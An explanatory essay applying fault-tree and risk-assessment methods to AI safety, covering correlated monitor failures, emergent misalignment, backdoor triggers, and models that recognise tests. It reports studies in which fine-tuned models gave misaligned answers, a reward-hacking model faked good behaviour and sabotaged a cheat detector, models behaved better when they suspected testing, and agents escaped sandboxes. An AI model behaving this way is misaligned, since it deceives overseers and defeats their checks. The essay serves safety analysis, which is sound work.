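Nuclear engineers have a simple way to include shared causes in a fault tree. They assume that a fraction of each part's failures, called β, comes from a cause that disables every copy at once. If each of two parts fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent and each misses 5% of dangerous actions (q = 0.05). A fifth of those misses have a shared cause (β = 0.2). Shared causes make both monitors miss the same action 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the time, and separate causes add (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.16%, so both miss 1.16% of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

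The formula also shows where to spend effort:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that every monitor misses |
| --- | --- |
| Two independent monitors | 0.25% |
| Two monitors, a fifth of misses shared | 1.16% |
| The same two, with separate misses halved | 1.04% |
| Three monitors, a fifth of misses shared | 1.01% |
| Two monitors, a tenth of misses shared | 0.70% |

A third monitor of the same kind barely helps, because the shared misses keep the combined miss rate from falling below 1%. Making the two monitors less alike helps far more. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that when several agents vote, adding more cannot reduce the failure rate below that of the program that combines their votes.

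A β of 0.2 may be too low for two copies of one model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one hands work to the other. When the two agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If two monitors overlapped that much and each missed 5% of dangerous actions, about 4.7% would get past both, so the second would catch almost nothing that the first missed. Part of the overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent works from what the first passes on. Two monitors reading the same transcript separately might overlap less.

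Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure can't go into the formula, because β depends on how often the two models are wrong together.

A developer can measure how often two particular monitors miss the same dangerous actions. On 2,000 transcripts known to contain a dangerous action, independent monitors would both miss about five, while the monitors in the example would both miss about 23. This measurement works because the misses are fairly common, but it doesn't work for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli show that the assumption of independence can be badly wrong even after a century of testing without a joint failure. For very reliable software, experiments can disprove independence but can't confirm it.

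Redundant hardware can also fail from a common cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. However, hardware designers can separate the power supplies, put the parts in different places and look for what they still have in common. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for AI is a monitor trained on different data, but large models are trained on much of the same internet data. A monitor that isn't a language model, such as a rule that blocks certain network addresses, is more likely to fail for different reasons.

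### A repair that spreads

A mechanic can fix a leaking valve in a pump station by replacing only that valve. The new valve may change the pressure elsewhere, but an engineer can follow the pipes to see where. A developer who retrains a model to correct one behaviour adjusts weights that also contribute to many others, and has no comparable way to trace which of them will change.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

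A comparison model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It also mattered that the user hadn't asked for insecure code, and training on such examples seems to have taught the model something more general about how to treat people.

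In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The model would have passed a release test that didn't include the trigger.

Later work found that the effect doesn't depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

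These researchers deliberately used bad examples, which a careful developer would try to exclude. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to fake good behaviour. When asked to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of runs. After ordinary safety training on chats, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent.

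The spread of a training change can also be useful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers reversed emergent misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples. Anthropic's advice data improved Claude's behaviour well beyond the dilemmas it covered. But the developer can learn how far a change has spread only by testing, whether the spread is helpful or harmful. A training repair therefore needs much wider retesting than a new valve does, covering even behaviours that nobody meant to change.

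### No part for the requirement

If a kettle catches fire, engineers can check the cutout that was meant to prevent it. When an AI model leaks confidential data, developers have no equivalent part to check, because no group of weights was designed to keep data private. They can still look for causes in the training data and the model's internal activity.

Training-data attribution estimates which examples contributed to an answer. The definitive method would be to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the answers, but repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an approximation to estimate how an answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a document. In tests on models with up to 52 billion weights, the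 influence on most answers was spread over many documents, so there was no single responsible document to remove. The estimated influence of a document could also fall almost to zero when two key phrases swapped places.

This makes attribution more useful for suggesting causes than for proving them. The evidence is stronger when a developer already suspects a specific cause, as OpenAI did with the "Nerdy" reward and the goblins, because the developer can then compare rewards directly or retrain a small model without the suspected data.

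Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is close to removing a part from a machine to see what stops working. But their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much simpler than a long agent task.

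In their work on persona features, OpenAI's researchers applied this approach to a safety failure. They found a pattern of activity associated with a "toxic persona" that became stronger in the misaligned models. Increasing it made a normal model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. A developer could list such a pattern in a hazard log as a warning sign, monitor it during training, and stop if it grew. However, a low reading wouldn't rule out the same behaviour arising in another way.

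### Tests that a model recognises

A cutout doesn't open more reliably because it is in a laboratory. Ordinary software can behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, turned up their emission controls during emissions tests, but engineers had written code to do this, and investigators could find it. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

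Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often in runs where it stated that the scenario was a test, but that comparison alone can't show whether believing this caused the difference. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered the reasoning of OpenAI models to make them more or less convinced they were being tested, and covert misbehaviour became less common when the models thought they were. Training against such behaviour had reduced it from 13% to 0.4% in one model but had also made the model mention testing more often, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

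The problem persists in newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later example.

A clean test result may be weaker evidence than it appears if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 300 trials but recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate rises from about 1% to 5%. If it recognises every trial, the result provides no evidence about real use. A model's output doesn't always show that it suspects a test, so the developer may not know how many trials it recognised.

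Models find it harder to recognise a test built from recorded conversations with real users than one built from invented scenarios, and developers can replay the recordings with a new model. Recordings are less useful for testing rare and dangerous situations, because few contain one. Developers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and if the model then behaves worse, its original score was too good.

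### Putting probabilities on the tree

When analysts lack reliable failure rates, some fill in the tree with expert judgement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI did this for criminals and other attackers who use AI. It built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. For each model, it estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause.

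The estimates came partly from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers and then revise their own. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. Both the experts and the models had to judge what a score on a test of hacking skill would mean for a real attack. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeated the calculation many times, using values drawn at random from the ranges they gave, to produce a range of possible losses.

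*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) covers a wider set of dangers but requires less precision. Assessors start with aspects of an AI system, such as its abilities and access, and trace how each could harm society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions.

The simulation makes the final range look more scientific than the estimates behind it. Suppose a model multiplies five estimates, each possibly too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12. If the experts share a misconception and every error points the same way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243. Running more simulations doesn't reduce either figure. Shared errors are a particular concern with simulated experts, because copies of one language model are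 likely to make the same mistakes.

Such numbers can still help compare options. If a safeguard halves the estimated loss under every reasonable set of assumptions, it is probably worth having, even if nobody knows the loss to within a factor of ten. The model can also show which estimate most affects the result and so deserves an experiment. A written estimate also gives critics something more specific to dispute than the word "acceptable".

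The data and the list of attacks can't justify a claim that a catastrophe is less likely than one in a million a year. The data don't cover events that rare, and the list could be missing the most important attack. An unsupported number can do more harm than no number, as AECL's figures for the Therac-25's computer did. A cautious analyst would give a range, label it as judgement, and check whether the most pessimistic value would change the decision.

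*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* avoids false precision in another way, by calculating the worst case without assuming that failures are independent. The resulting guarantee is often weak. For a chain of ten agents that must all succeed, the guaranteed success rate is zero whenever their average reliability is below 90%. The chain may still succeed, but the agents' individual reliability figures aren't enough to rule out that it always fails. Testing the whole chain gives a better estimate than multiplying the ten figures together.

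### What is easier to test in a model

Learned software also has advantages for investigating failures. A developer can save an exact copy of the model that failed, give it the same input a thousand times, and change one word at a time to see which words affect the result. AECL's engineers spent a day in Tyler trying to reproduce a Therac-25 overdose and could not. An AI developer with the transcript and the weights can often start trying to reproduce a failure within minutes, although some models give different answers to the same input and a few failures will be hard to repeat.

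Tests are also quick to run. At one second per trial, a single copy would complete 300,000 trials in three and a half days, and a hundred copies would need less than an hour. Fast testing suits systems that make a few important decisions, which resembles Butler and Finelli's exception for slow systems. Popular products also accumulate hours of use quickly. A million copies running continuously would reach ten billion hours in about 14 months. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the testing would have been done on customers, but the record could reveal failures too rare for any laboratory to find.

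The older methods still work on the ordinary code and hardware around the model, such as permissions, network barriers and payment limits. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access like an untrusted account's. They want every action with outside effects to pass through a checkpoint that the agent can't switch off.

Multiplying failure rates is also unreliable here, because a capable model may make most of its attempts exactly where the barrier is weak. If tests show that a model attempts a forbidden payment in fewer than one run in 100, and the payment limit fails one time in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives less than one in a million. That calculation assumes the two failures are independent. A kettle can't look for a weakness in its own cutout, but the agents at OpenAI searched for ways out of their sandboxes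 and found them.

It is safer to calculate the risk without relying on the model's good behaviour. The analyst assumes that the model will attempt the forbidden payment and asks whether the barrier would hold, even if the model tries many times. As with the timer plug and the empty kettle, the analyst treats one safeguard as already out of action. The estimated risk will be higher than one in a million, but it depends on ordinary software that engineers can inspect and test. The estimate can remain valid when the developer retrains the model, although engineers need to attack the barrier again if the new model is more capable.
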